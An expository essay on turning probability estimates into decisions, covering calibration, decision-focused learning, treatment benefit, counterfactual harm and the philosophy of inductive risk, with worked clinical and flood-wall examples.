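A model is calibrated if events it gives a probability of 20% happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for its other outputs. Calibration alone does not make a model useful. Suppose 20 of a clinic's 100 patients have a 55% chance of an emergency and 80 have a 5% chance, so the clinic should expect about 15 emergencies. A model that outputs 15% for everyone is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the clinic decide whom to refer. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point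 about constant forecasts, which are easy to certify as calibrated.

Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to patients at higher risk. A model can have it without being calibrated, for example if it halves every patient's true risk. The table compares three models by their Brier scores and the total expected harm to the 100 patients when a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm.

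| Output for the 20 and the 80 | Brier score | Harm if a miss costs 10 | Harm if a miss costs 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% and 15% | 0.128 | 85 | 85 |
| 55% and 5% | 0.088 | 49 | 85 |
| 27.5% and 2.5% | 0.103 | 49 | 129 |

Halving the predicted risks does no harm when the loss from a miss is 10, because both groups stay on the correct side of the 9.1% threshold. When the loss is 30, the threshold falls to 3.2% and the clinic should refer everyone, but it would send 80 patients home if it used the halved risks. The model that halves the risks then does more harm than the constant forecast despite its good discrimination, because it is poorly calibrated.

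The Brier score measures both calibration and discrimination. It equals b(1 − b), where b is the overall share of emergencies, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for discrimination. The penalty is the average squared gap between the outputs and the actual frequencies, and the credit is the variance of those frequencies across the model's outputs. For the model that halves the risks, this is 0.128 + 0.016 − 0.040, or about 0.103.

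The two faults need different repairs. A developer can compare the model's outputs with outcomes in fresh data and learn that an output of 27.5% should be 55%. If a model gives every patient 15%, adjusting that number can't distinguish patients at higher risk from those at lower risk, so the model needs better evidence about each patient.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC), a popular measure of discrimination, does not depend on calibration. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with an emergency gets a higher output than one without, counting ties as half. Both models that separate the two groups have an AUC of 0.81. Flores and colleagues repeat the statistician David Hand's objection that, for a calibrated model, AUC amounts to an average of threshold losses in which the model's own outputs determine how much each threshold counts. How bad a missed cancer is considered to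 be therefore depends on the model's outputs, when the people affected should decide it.

### Rare events and changed base rates

A calibrated model can become miscalibrated when the clinic moves it to a population where emergencies are more or less common. By Bayes' rule, the odds of an emergency given the symptoms are the base odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common those symptoms are among emergencies than among other patients. If only the base rate changes, the correction is

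new odds = model's odds × (new base odds / training base odds).

Suppose the developer trained the model on equal numbers of patients with and without emergencies, which gives base odds of 1. In a population where 5% of patients have an emergency, the base odds are 5 to 95, or 1/19. An output of 50% is odds of 1, and adjusting for the new base odds multiplies this by 1/19, so the correct probability is 5%. The 50% output implies that the symptoms are equally common in both groups, so the patient's risk is the base rate.

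| Output of the model trained on balanced data | Correct value at a base rate of 5% | Correct value at a base rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 1% |
| 90% | 32% | 8% |
| 99% | 84% | 50% |

The clinic can either correct the outputs and keep its 9.1% threshold, or leave the outputs as they are and raise the threshold to 65.5%. If it did neither, it would refer patients whose true chance of an emergency was as low as 0.5%. Referring a patient at 0.5% would add about 0.94 units of expected loss, compared with 0.65 for sending home the patient with a 15% chance.

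The correction assumes that emergencies look the same in both populations, and that non-emergencies do too. It would be wrong if the new clinic saw emergencies at an earlier stage, with milder symptoms. It would also be wrong if emergencies were more common only because the new clinic's patients were older, and the model already took age into account. A 70-year-old with given symptoms would have the same risk as before, so the correction would count age twice. A clinic therefore needs to know why the base rate changed as well as by how much.

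Even a clinic that is sure of the relative costs of false positives and false negatives may face a range of base rates. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) therefore proposes evaluating medical models at a fixed cost ratio and averaging over the base rates that might occur.

A scoring rule can also barely penalize a model that ignores rare events. If an event happens once in 1,000 cases, a model that always outputs 0 has a Brier score of 0.001000, while one that always outputs the correct 0.1% has 0.000999. But if a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the first model leads to never acting, with an expected loss per case equal to 10 false alarms, and the second leads to always acting, with an expected loss of about 1. The logarithmic score does separate the two models, because it is infinite if an event happens after a forecast of 0.

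Checking the calibration of such small probabilities takes a lot of data. If the true rate is 0.1%, there is a 37% chance of seeing no events in 1,000 cases. At half that rate, the chance is 61%. A thousand cases are therefore too few to distinguish the two rates reliably, though the decision to act could depend on which one is right.

### One estimate for every loss function

One argument for keeping estimation fully separate from costs is that, with two states, the evidence about a patient affects the expected loss of each action only through the probability p. Someone who knows the true p can therefore find the best action for any loss function without looking at the data again. For a quantity such as the height of a flood, the estimator has to supply the whole distribution, because the quantile needed depends on the costs.

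*Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) uses infection as an example. The probability that someone is infected could help decide both whether they should go for a walk and whether they should go to work in a nursing home, though a mistake would do very different amounts of harm. It could also help decide whether to give them a future treatment, whose drawbacks might not have been known when the model was trained. But learning the true probability for every person is generally impossible with limited data and computing power, so the question is how well an imperfect model's estimates can serve such different decisions.

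Zhao and colleagues answer with a property called decision calibration. Take a set of loss functions that users might have, together with the decision rules that would be best under them. A model is decision calibrated for this set if, for each combination of loss and rule, the average loss computed from the model's own probabilities equals the average loss that actually occurs. It follows that:

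- Users do at least as well by minimizing expected loss with their own costs as by using the rule for any other loss function in the set.
- Users know in advance how much loss to expect on average.

This matters most when there are many possible states. Full calibration requires that, among all cases given the same list of probabilities, each state occurs at its listed rate. The data needed for this can grow exponentially with the number of states. Zhao and colleagues proved that if users choose among a limited number of actions, the data needed for decision calibration grow only polynomially with the numbers of states and actions. Their method adjusts an existing model, and it improved decisions in tests on images of skin lesions and everyday objects.

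They also showed that confidence calibration, a common alternative, guarantees little. It covers only the most probable state, so that when a model gives its top answer 70%, that answer is right 70% of the time. Confidence calibration is equivalent to decision calibration for users who either accept the top answer or abstain, and who regard all wrong answers as equally bad. Suppose a model correctly gives "harmless mole" 70%, but gives melanoma 2% when the true probability is 20%. Its confidence is well calibrated, but a doctor who relied on the 2% could miss many cancers.

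Decision calibration concerns averages over a population, and it compares only rules that use the model's probabilities, so a rule that also uses the patient's age could do better. Omniprediction allows comparison with rules that use such features. An omnipredictor is a single model that, for every loss function in some family, leads to decisions nearly as good as those of the best rule in a comparison class, such as all linear rules based on patients' features. This holds even if that rule was chosen for that particular loss function.

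In one of Gopalan and colleagues' examples, the probability of the event is x₁/(x₁ + x₂) for two measured features x₁ and x₂. The best boundary at threshold t is the line (1 − t)x₁ = t × x₂. This line is x₁ = x₂ at a threshold of 50% and x₂ = 10x₁ at the clinic's 1/11, so changing the costs rotates it. Moving the cut-off on a single linear score only shifts the line without rotating it, so a linear model trained for one cost ratio cannot be adapted to another, even by recalibration.

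Gopalan and colleagues proved that a model is an omnipredictor for a broad family of convex loss functions if it is multicalibrated, meaning roughly that it is calibrated within many overlapping groups as well as overall. There are efficient ways to train such a model if some algorithm can do slightly better than guessing whenever a rule in the comparison class does reasonably well. The guarantee is only relative to that class, so if the class consists of linear rules and all of them are bad at spotting emergencies, an omnipredictor that matches the best of them may be bad too.

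*Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) proved that an omnipredictor's probabilities can also be wrong on average. Suppose half of all cases are positive, but in a pattern that no rule in the comparison class can detect. A model that outputs 50% for every case then does about as well as any of those rules. Raising its output to 100% for the positive cases can only improve decisions, so the model is still an omnipredictor, but its average output is now 75% when the true rate is 50%.

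A hospital that used this model to plan its beds would prepare for too many patients. Casacuberta and colleagues showed that a stronger guarantee avoids this problem by requiring the model's probabilities to predict correctly how its decisions will compare with those of rival rules. Under mild conditions, this guarantee implies a form of calibration. A user who needs reliable forecasts of harm as well as good actions should therefore check calibration separately.

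### Training the estimator on the decision

Decision-focused learning takes the opposite approach and trains the estimator on the losses from the resulting decisions. An early example, *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (2017), by Elmachtoub and Grigas, deals with problems such as finding the fastest route when the travel time on each road is uncertain. The usual method fits predicted travel times to past ones and then picks a route. Their method instead trains the predictor to reduce regret, which is the extra travel time of the chosen route compared with the best one. Regret can jump when a prediction changes slightly, so they train on a smoother substitute called SPO+.

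The argument for this is that every model makes errors and only some of them affect decisions. In the tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning*, Mo Liu (2026) stresses that more accurate predictions do not in general produce better decisions. Of models A and B above, for example, the one with the better Brier score did more harm. In terms of Schervish's result, training for one cost ratio puts all the weight on one threshold. The resulting score is proper but not strictly proper, because any output on the correct side of the threshold scores equally well.

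*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) compares fitting a probability model by maximum likelihood, which amounts to minimizing the logarithmic score, with choosing its parameters to minimize the loss from decisions on past data. In its analysis, the better approach depends on whether the family of models contains the true distribution.

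If the model family contains the true distribution, separate estimation and joint training both approach the best decision as the data grow. In large samples, separate estimation is no more likely than joint training to exceed any given amount of regret, because regret depends on the squared errors in the parameters and maximum likelihood uses large samples most efficiently. If the family does not contain the true distribution, separate estimation settles on the model statistically closest to it, while joint training settles on the model whose decisions have the least regret. Joint training then does at least as well in the long run, and any gap remains as the data grow.

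The flood wall example shows both the benefit and the drawback of joint training. Suppose flood heights follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 meter, but the engineers fit a normal distribution. With plenty of data, maximum likelihood gives a mean and standard deviation of 1 meter. If a meter of shortfall costs 99 times as much as a meter of excess, joint training produces a normal distribution with the correct 99% quantile, for example by keeping the mean and raising the standard deviation to 1.55 meters.

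| Cost ratio | Best wall | Wall from maximum likelihood | Wall from joint training at 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 4.61 m | 3.33 m (cost 29% higher) | 4.61 m (no extra cost) |
| 10 | 2.40 m | 2.34 m (cost 0.1% higher) | 3.07 m (cost 8% higher) |

Joint training avoids a large loss at the ratio it was designed for. But if the ratio later falls to 10, the resulting model leads to a wall that is too high, and the engineers have to retrain the model. They also cannot read the model's standard deviation as an estimate of how much floods vary.

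Recent benchmarks show a similar pattern. Lee, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*, trained linear models to predict the costs of 40 links in a grid, then used the predictions to choose the lowest-cost route across it. When the true relationship was only mildly nonlinear, regret was 0.14% of the lowest possible cost after training on squared error and 0.12% after training with SPO+. The gap was much larger when the relationship was highly nonlinear and a linear model fitted badly. The researchers then tested the same models on a route between two other corners of the grid.

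| Training method | Regret on the original route | Regret on the new route |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 15.4% | 14.0% |
| SPO+ | 4.4% | 43.4% |
| PEAR | 4.2% | 21.4% |

PEAR, the paper's own method, keeps only the part of the prediction error that can change the decision. On the new route, both decision-focused methods did worse than ordinary training, apparently because they had learned which links the original route used rather than the cost of every link.

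But joint training sometimes transfers well. In another task, the models predicted the values of 100 items and chose which to pack under a weight limit. When the limit was tightened, SPO+ had less than half the regret of squared-error training (2.0% against 4.3%). When the limit was loosened to nine tenths of the total weight, SPO+ was slightly worse (3.1% against 2.7%). PEAR was best in both cases. These tests changed the available choices, not the relative cost of errors, so they are only indirect evidence about a clinic whose cost ratio changes.

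Other results suggest that the benefit of decision-focused training depends on the problem. In *3D-Learning* (2026), it improved decisions by 6.1% on average over squared-error training, but did slightly worse on some datasets. *Scalable Decision Focused Learning via Online Trainable Surrogates* (2025) notes that when costs are linear, joint training helps mainly if the true distribution is unknown or the model is too simple. It argues that the advantage can be more robust when costs are nonlinear, however flexible the predictor is. That seems to be an argument against predicting a single value more than against separate estimation, since a full distribution would also let the user calculate nonlinear costs. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that training language models on probabilities alone did not necessarily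 improve their decisions.

Joint training can adapt to changing costs if it continues during use. *Online Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) gives algorithms that update the model after each decision, once the cost function is revealed. But these updates require feedback on costs, and a clinic may never find out what happened to a patient it sent home.

In *Contextual Decision Making*, Hong, Huang and Li (2026) compare learning the expected cost for one task with learning the distribution of outcomes. They recommend learning the expected cost for a stable, specialized task, and the distribution when several teams face the same uncertainty with different costs or constraints. Although the expected cost is a narrower target, it isn't always easier to learn, because it can change abruptly where the distribution changes smoothly.

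This favors separate estimation for the clinic, because its cost ratio is open to dispute and may change. If the model is too simple to be accurate everywhere, its developers can train it with a proper score that gives extra weight to the plausible thresholds, say from 5% to 17% for cost ratios between about 20 and 5, and some weight to all the others. The model would then be most accurate near the thresholds the clinic is likely to use, and the clinic could still change its costs without retraining the model.

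## Measuring harm and whether action is necessary

Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug and two patients who could take it. Even if the hospital accurately estimates each patient's probability of harm, it can treat the wrong one, because those estimates don't measure how much difference treatment would make.

| Patient | Risk of death untreated | Risk of death treated | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
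| A | 40% | 38% | 2 points |
| B | 10% | 2% | 8 points |

A hospital that ranks patients by risk gives the dose to A and can expect 0.38 + 0.10 = 0.48 deaths. If it ranks them by benefit instead, it gives the dose to B and can expect 0.40 + 0.02 = 0.42. Over 100 such pairs, ranking by benefit reduces expected deaths from 48 to 42.

Risk is also a poor guide when there are enough doses for everyone. Let r0 be a patient's risk without the drug, r1 the risk with it, and k the harm from side effects, on a scale where a death counts as 1. Treatment lowers expected harm when r0 − r1 > k. If the side effects are as bad as a 3% risk of death, the hospital should treat B and not A, although A is four times as likely to die. A single threshold on risk works if the drug removes the same fraction of everyone's risk, because the benefit is then proportional to the risk, but here the drug removes a twentieth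 of A's risk and four fifths of B's.

The general rule in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (Dawid and Senn, 2023) is to treat patients in order of how much treatment raises their chance of recovery, until the doses run out or treatment would not raise the next patient's chance. No other rule that uses the same information about the patients leads to more expected recoveries.

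### Why a risk model does not supply the benefit

Each patient has two potential outcomes, one with the drug and one without, and the hospital sees only one of them. The drug's benefit is a causal quantity because it compares the two. A model trained on past outcomes instead estimates the risk under whatever treatment such patients received. Suppose doctors have always given the drug to patients like B, and 2% of them died. A model that outputs 2% for these patients is perfectly calibrated, but if the hospital concluded that they didn't need the drug and withheld it, their risk would rise to 10%.

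Comparing treated with untreated patients in medical records may not show how much a drug helps, since doctors often treat the sicker patients. A randomized trial assigns the drug by chance, so the difference in death rates between the two groups estimates the average benefit. With enough data, researchers can estimate the benefit separately for patients with different features.

*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in intensive care. Risk models help doctors recognize sepsis but do not specify the next treatment. A system that imitates doctors copies their treatments whether or not they worked. One that picks the treatment with the best estimated outcome tends to choose treatments that doctors rarely gave to similar patients, for which the estimates are least reliable.

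Ranking by benefit is therefore better in principle, but benefit is harder to estimate than risk. Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, measured how much this matters using five randomized trials of grants to very poor families in India, job training, licorice for sore throats after surgery, acupuncture for headaches, and small school classes. Earlier studies had each covered a single field, such as reminders to students about financial aid.

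In most of the trials, people at higher risk seemed to benefit somewhat more, but the estimates were very uncertain. Targeting by estimated benefit was clearly better than targeting by risk only in the trial of small classes. It also looked better for job training, though that difference could have been chance, and the other three trials showed no clear difference. Sharma and Wilder also simulated a much better estimator by letting it use people's actual outcomes. With it, targeting by benefit did better in all five trials, and usually still did better when they biased the estimates. The simulation probably overstates the gain, because it used the same outcomes in ranking people and in measuring success. Risk may be an acceptable substitute where nobody can estimate benefit well, but a hospital would need some evidence that the two rise together.

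### Accurate predictions that do harm

Using a risk model to decide treatment can harm patients without worsening the model's measured performance. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2023) describes a cancer center that wants to spare some dying patients the side effects of radiotherapy. The center builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumor growth rate, and gives radiotherapy only to the patients with the best predicted survival, whose tumors grow slowly. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiation, so the center now withholds treatment from the patients who would have benefited from it.

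Suppose the two groups are the same size and radiotherapy does not affect survival when the tumor grows slowly. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow tumors treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survival, slow tumors | 60% | 60% |
| Survival, fast tumors | 40% | 20% |
| Overall survival | 50% | 40% |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The model predicted that patients with fast-growing tumors would do worse, and withholding their treatment made that prediction more accurate. Anyone monitoring only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

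The reverse can also happen. Suppose no patients were receiving a certain treatment, and a model divides them into two equally large groups with death risks of 40% and 10%. If doctors then treat the higher-risk group and its risk falls to 10%, the AUC drops from 0.70 to 0.50, which is no better than chance. A hospital might withdraw the model because of this drop, even though it had been saving lives.

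Calibration is more sensitive to such changes but doesn't show whether they are good. In the radiotherapy example, the model gives patients with fast-growing tumors a 40% chance of survival and only 20% survive, so a calibration check would reveal a problem. But the model would also fail the check if the new policy had helped these patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, then for every kind of patient, either the treatment stayed the same or the treatment had no effect on the outcome.

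Their proofs cover a simple case with two kinds of patients and a previous policy of treating everyone or no one. Their simulations of this case produced harmful models with a stable or rising AUC, even when treatment effects were not extreme. They found that guidance from American and European drug regulators on monitoring such models focused on predictive performance. They argue that the best test is to give the model to a random selection of caregivers and compare their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients.

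### The probability of necessity

A trial shows how many more patients survive with a drug, but not which survivors needed it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined the probability of necessity as the probability that an outcome would not have happened without an action, given that the action was taken and the outcome followed. For a patient who took the drug and lived, it is the probability that they would have died without it.

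Trial data generally cannot determine this number. Of 100 patients like A, 62 survive with the drug and 60 without it. The drug might save two and kill none. It might instead save all 40 who would have died without it and kill 38 who would have lived. The trial data fit both cases, because no patient can be both treated and untreated. Dawid and Senn give formulas for bounds on this number, which produce the following ranges for the two patients.

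| Patient | Saved by the drug | Killed by the drug | Probability of necessity for a treated survivor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% to 40% | 0% to 38% | 3% to 65% |
| B | 8% to 10% | 0% to 2% | 8% to 10% |

The ranges for B are narrow because nearly everyone like B survives with the drug. They shrink to a single value only if the outcome is certain under one of the two options, which Dawid and Senn call "a most unusual state of affairs".

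### Counterfactual harm

Anyone who thinks causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one will care whom a treatment kills. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, consider a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%.

| Per 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
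|---|---|---|
| Survive | 80 | 80 |
| Saved by the treatment | 30 | 40 |
| Killed by it, but would have lived | 0 | 10 |

The last two rows assume that treatment 2 is equally likely to kill patients who would have lived untreated and patients who would have died. A rule based only on survival ranks the two treatments equally, but Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1. The probability of necessity would not explain this preference, since it is higher for survivors of treatment 2 (40 out of 80) than for survivors of treatment 1 (30 out of 80).

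Their definition follows a common philosophical account, on which an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. The harm is how far the person's utility falls below what it would have been under a default action, such as no treatment, or zero if it doesn't fall below. The benefit is the corresponding gain. An action's expected utility, compared with the default, is therefore its expected benefit minus its expected harm. Treatments 1 and 2 both have a net benefit of 30 (30 − 0 and 40 − 10), so someone who maximizes expected utility is indifferent between them, and will accept any extra harm that brings an equal extra benefit. Richens and colleagues propose also subtracting a penalty proportional to the expected harm, and any positive penalty makes treatment 1 the better choice.

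An action is strictly harmful if another action has at least as much expected utility and causes less expected harm. One theorem shows that, for nearly any utility function that depends on outcomes, the world could change in a way that makes maximizing expected utility lead to a strictly harmful action. A second theorem, which needs at least two actions besides the default, extends this to every objective that scores only actions and their outcomes. For example, a designer could penalize deaths after treatment 2 more heavily. But if treatment 2 later became safe and treatment 1 began to kill people, the penalty would still favor treatment 1, and retraining on new data with the same objective would not correct this.

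The first theorem is weaker than it sounds because it only concerns ties. An action that maximizes expected utility can be strictly harmful only if another action has exactly the same expected utility. If treatment 2 saved one more patient than treatment 1, choosing treatment 2 would not be strictly harmful by this definition, though many doctors might still object. Neither theorem shows how likely the troublesome changes are.

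However, the penalty can matter in practice. Richens and colleagues applied it to a model of how patients respond to different doses of the drug aripiprazole. Compared with the most effective dose, a somewhat lower one reduced expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%. A doctor who looked only at the average effect would have had little reason to consider the lower dose.

### Counting harm caused as worse than harm allowed

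*Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang, 2022) builds the asymmetry into the utilities. It divides patients into four types by what would happen to them with and without treatment.

| | Would live untreated | Would die untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Would live if treated | Treatment is harmless | Treatment is useful |
| Would die if treated | Treatment is harmful | Treatment is useless |

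Let g be the gain from treating someone for whom treatment is useful, and l the loss from treating someone for whom it is harmful. If treatment has no other costs, the hospital should treat when g × (share saved) > l × (share killed). The share saved equals the net reduction in deaths plus the share killed, so the condition becomes

net reduction in deaths > (l/g − 1) × share killed.

If l equals g, the right side is zero and the hospital needs only the net reduction, which a trial can measure. If killing a patient counts as twice as bad as failing to save one, the net reduction has to exceed the share killed. The hospital should still treat B, because the reduction is 8% and the drug kills at most 2%. For A, the reduction is 2% and the share killed could be anything from 0% to 38%, so even a perfect trial would not show whether the hospital should treat A.

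Ben-Michael and colleagues suggest choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case loss compared with some alternative. The choice can depend on the alternative. The hospital should withhold the drug from A if the alternative is never treating, because the drug could do a lot of damage, but give it if the alternative is always treating, because withholding it could lose the 2% benefit. When Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to an invasive heart test, the recommended policies varied substantially with the alternative and with the utilities.

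### The case against counterfactual utilities

Critics object first that nobody can check these quantities. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, point out that patients would almost never learn which of the four types they belonged to, so no one could judge a policy's performance by direct observation. Koch and Imai, in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025), proved that data can identify the expected loss only if the loss is additive, meaning roughly that it is a sum of separate terms for each potential outcome. In the table above, this requires l to equal g, which rules out the asymmetry that motivated the approach.

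A second objection is that giving extra weight to harm can lead to more deaths. Suppose a drug saves five patients in 100 and kills four others. A hospital that counts killing a patient as twice as bad as failing to save one would withhold the drug, and one more patient in every 100 would die. Dawid and Senn find it hard to see this as ethical and call the approach "dangerously misguided". Its supporters can coherently reply that they never aimed only to minimize deaths. But patients who don't know whether the drug would save or kill them would have a better chance of surviving under the ordinary rule.

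Critics have also tried to show that the approach leads to absurd choices. *Russian roulette* (Gelman and Mikhaeil, 2024) compares two games with death risks of 1/6 and 1/7. Suppose a life saved by choosing the safer game counts half as much as one saved by choosing the other, and the outcomes of the two games are independent. The safer game then scores 0.5 × 6/7 × 1/6 = 0.071 and the more dangerous one scores 5/6 × 1/7 = 0.119, so maximizing the utility means choosing the more dangerous game. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) constructs a hypothetical case with three options for tuberculosis.

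| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die, 5/6 keep a latent infection |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively resistant tuberculosis, 1/2 recover with side effects |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop tuberculosis resistant to weak antibiotics, 1/6 recover fully |

At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. But at least two thirds do better on nothing than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who always switched to the option that helps at least as many patients as it harms could go from nothing to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, then back to nothing. This rule ignores how much better or worse each outcome is, whereas expected utility takes that into account.

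*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) replies that the preferences are consistent. They satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms when they rank complete sets of potential outcomes, and can appear circular only when one looks at realized outcomes. The paper also applies the roulette numbers to cash bail, a more sympathetic setting. Suppose 86% of arrestees avoid rearrest under cash bail and 83% if released. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest for 14% of them and causes one for 12%. A judge who gives more weight to harm caused by the state could reasonably release them. But the paper acknowledges that an ordinary utility with a fixed penalty for intervening can make the same recommendation, so the example does not show that a judge needs counterfactual utilities. Showing that the preferences are consistent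 also does not make the quantities easier to estimate.

The most practical debate is whether counterfactual reasoning can detect harm that ordinary analysis misses. Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl described a hypothetical drug that reduced men's deaths by 28 percentage points in a trial. By adding data on men who chose whether to take it, they deduced that 21% of all men would die if they took the drug but live if they didn't. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) found the same harm using ordinary averages. The drug lowered deaths by 70 percentage points among men who would have chosen it and raised them by 70 points among the others. Sarvet and Stensrud proved that, with the same data, the two methods always agree on whether there is detectable harm.

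This suggests that a hospital worried about killing patients should look for a measurable feature that separates the patients a treatment helps from those it harms. If the hospital finds one, it can treat only the patients who would benefit, which reduces both the harm and total deaths. Otherwise, when two treatments have similar average benefits, as treatments 1 and 2 do, it can still prefer the one whose plausible harm is lower.

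### The least harmful action that is enough

In the examples so far, the only alternative to acting has been to do nothing or to use another drug. Often there are milder actions, and whether a drastic one is necessary depends on what the milder ones would achieve. Suppose someone may be carrying a dangerous infection. The table gives the expected harm to other people and the burden on the person under four policies. The figures are invented, and both are in the same units.

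| Policy | Harm to others | Burden on the person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Daily tests and a mask | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Isolation at home | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Detention | 2 | 12 | 14 |

If detention and doing nothing were the only options, detention would be justified, because it lowers the total from 20 to 14. But tests and a mask would prevent 16 units of harm, compared with 18 for detention, and impose 11 fewer units of burden. A system that only classifies people as "dangerous" or "safe" and detains the dangerous ones never makes this comparison. Even perfect probabilities would not help, because tests and a mask are not on its list of actions.

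Necessity can serve as a rule for choosing an action. Among the actions that reduce expected harm to an acceptable level, the rule selects the one that does the least harm itself. If the acceptable level is 4, the rule selects tests and a mask, the same choice that minimizes total expected harm. If the level is 3, it selects isolation at home, although this adds 4 units of burden to prevent 1 unit of harm. The rule protects people from needlessly drastic measures, but it works well only if someone sets the acceptable level with the burdens in mind. Minimizing total expected harm doesn't require such a level, but it needs a common scale for the two kinds of harm, and people may dispute who should set that scale.

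Many courts use four steps to review a measure that restricts someone's rights. They ask whether it serves a legitimate aim, whether it helps achieve that aim, whether a less restrictive measure would do as well, and whether the burden is proportionate to the gain. The third step is the test of necessity, and in its strict form only equally effective alternatives count. Detention would pass this test because tests and a mask leave slightly more risk. The court would have to reject detention at the fourth step, where it weighs the 2 units of extra protection against the 11 of extra burden. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights sets a stricter standard for lethal force, which must be "absolutely necessary".

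The law of armed conflict contains similar rules. Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, prohibits attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Article 57 also applies the rule of least harm. When several targets offer a similar military advantage, the attacker must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

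Under Article 50 of the Protocol, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must consider that person a civilian. A modal rule would treat someone with a 60% chance of being a combatant as a combatant, while Article 50 presumes that person is a civilian, even though this is less likely. A high decision threshold would have a similar effect. For example, if killing a civilian were 19 times as bad as sparing a combatant, an attack would require a 95% probability that the person is a combatant. But a threshold set this way falls as the target's military value rises, and nothing in the text of Article 50 weakens the presumption for more valuable targets.

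The article does not specify how much doubt triggers the presumption. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol, it declared that the presumption applies only if substantial doubt remains after an assessment of the available information, and that it does not override a commander's duty to protect their troops. On that reading, the harm that could result from holding back can again affect how the attacker treats a person of uncertain status. The presumption concerns only the person's status, so an attacker who overcomes it must still show that the expected harm to other civilians would not be excessive.

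## Who sets the costs

Every decision threshold depends on a judgment about how bad each error is. In principle, the people who estimate the probabilities can leave that judgment to others, but philosophers of science have disagreed since the 1950s about whether anyone can fully separate the two jobs.

### Can an estimate be free of values?

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot leave it to others to weigh the harms of error. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, and evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. A scientist should be much surer before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly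 accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

The same reasoning can determine how much testing is enough. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a regulator deciding whether to release an AI model after safety tests that found no failures. Suppose the regulator thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts from even odds that the model is unsafe. The tests have to lower those odds to 1 in 100. The paper calculates that this takes at least 915 tests if an unsafe model would do harm in 1% of them, and at least 92,097 if it would do harm in 0.01%.

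Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain active virus, which a doctor might give to children and a vet to pet monkeys. Suppose, with invented figures, that the batch is 99.5% likely to be safe. If giving children a bad batch is 1,000 times as bad as discarding a good one, the doctor should require a 99.9% probability of safety and discard the batch. If the ratio for monkeys is 50, the vet should require 98% and use it. A scientist who declared the batch "safe" or "unsafe" would give one of them the wrong answer, but reporting the 99.5% probability would let both decide correctly. Omnipredictors, described earlier, have the same purpose.

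Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 99.5% is accepting the hypothesis that it is 99.5%, which again requires a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered Rudner's objection one of the most serious difficulties for his own view. The objection seems less serious for a decision-maker who only needs an expected loss. As shown earlier, a clinic that is unsure of its 12% estimate can average over the possible values without a cost ratio.

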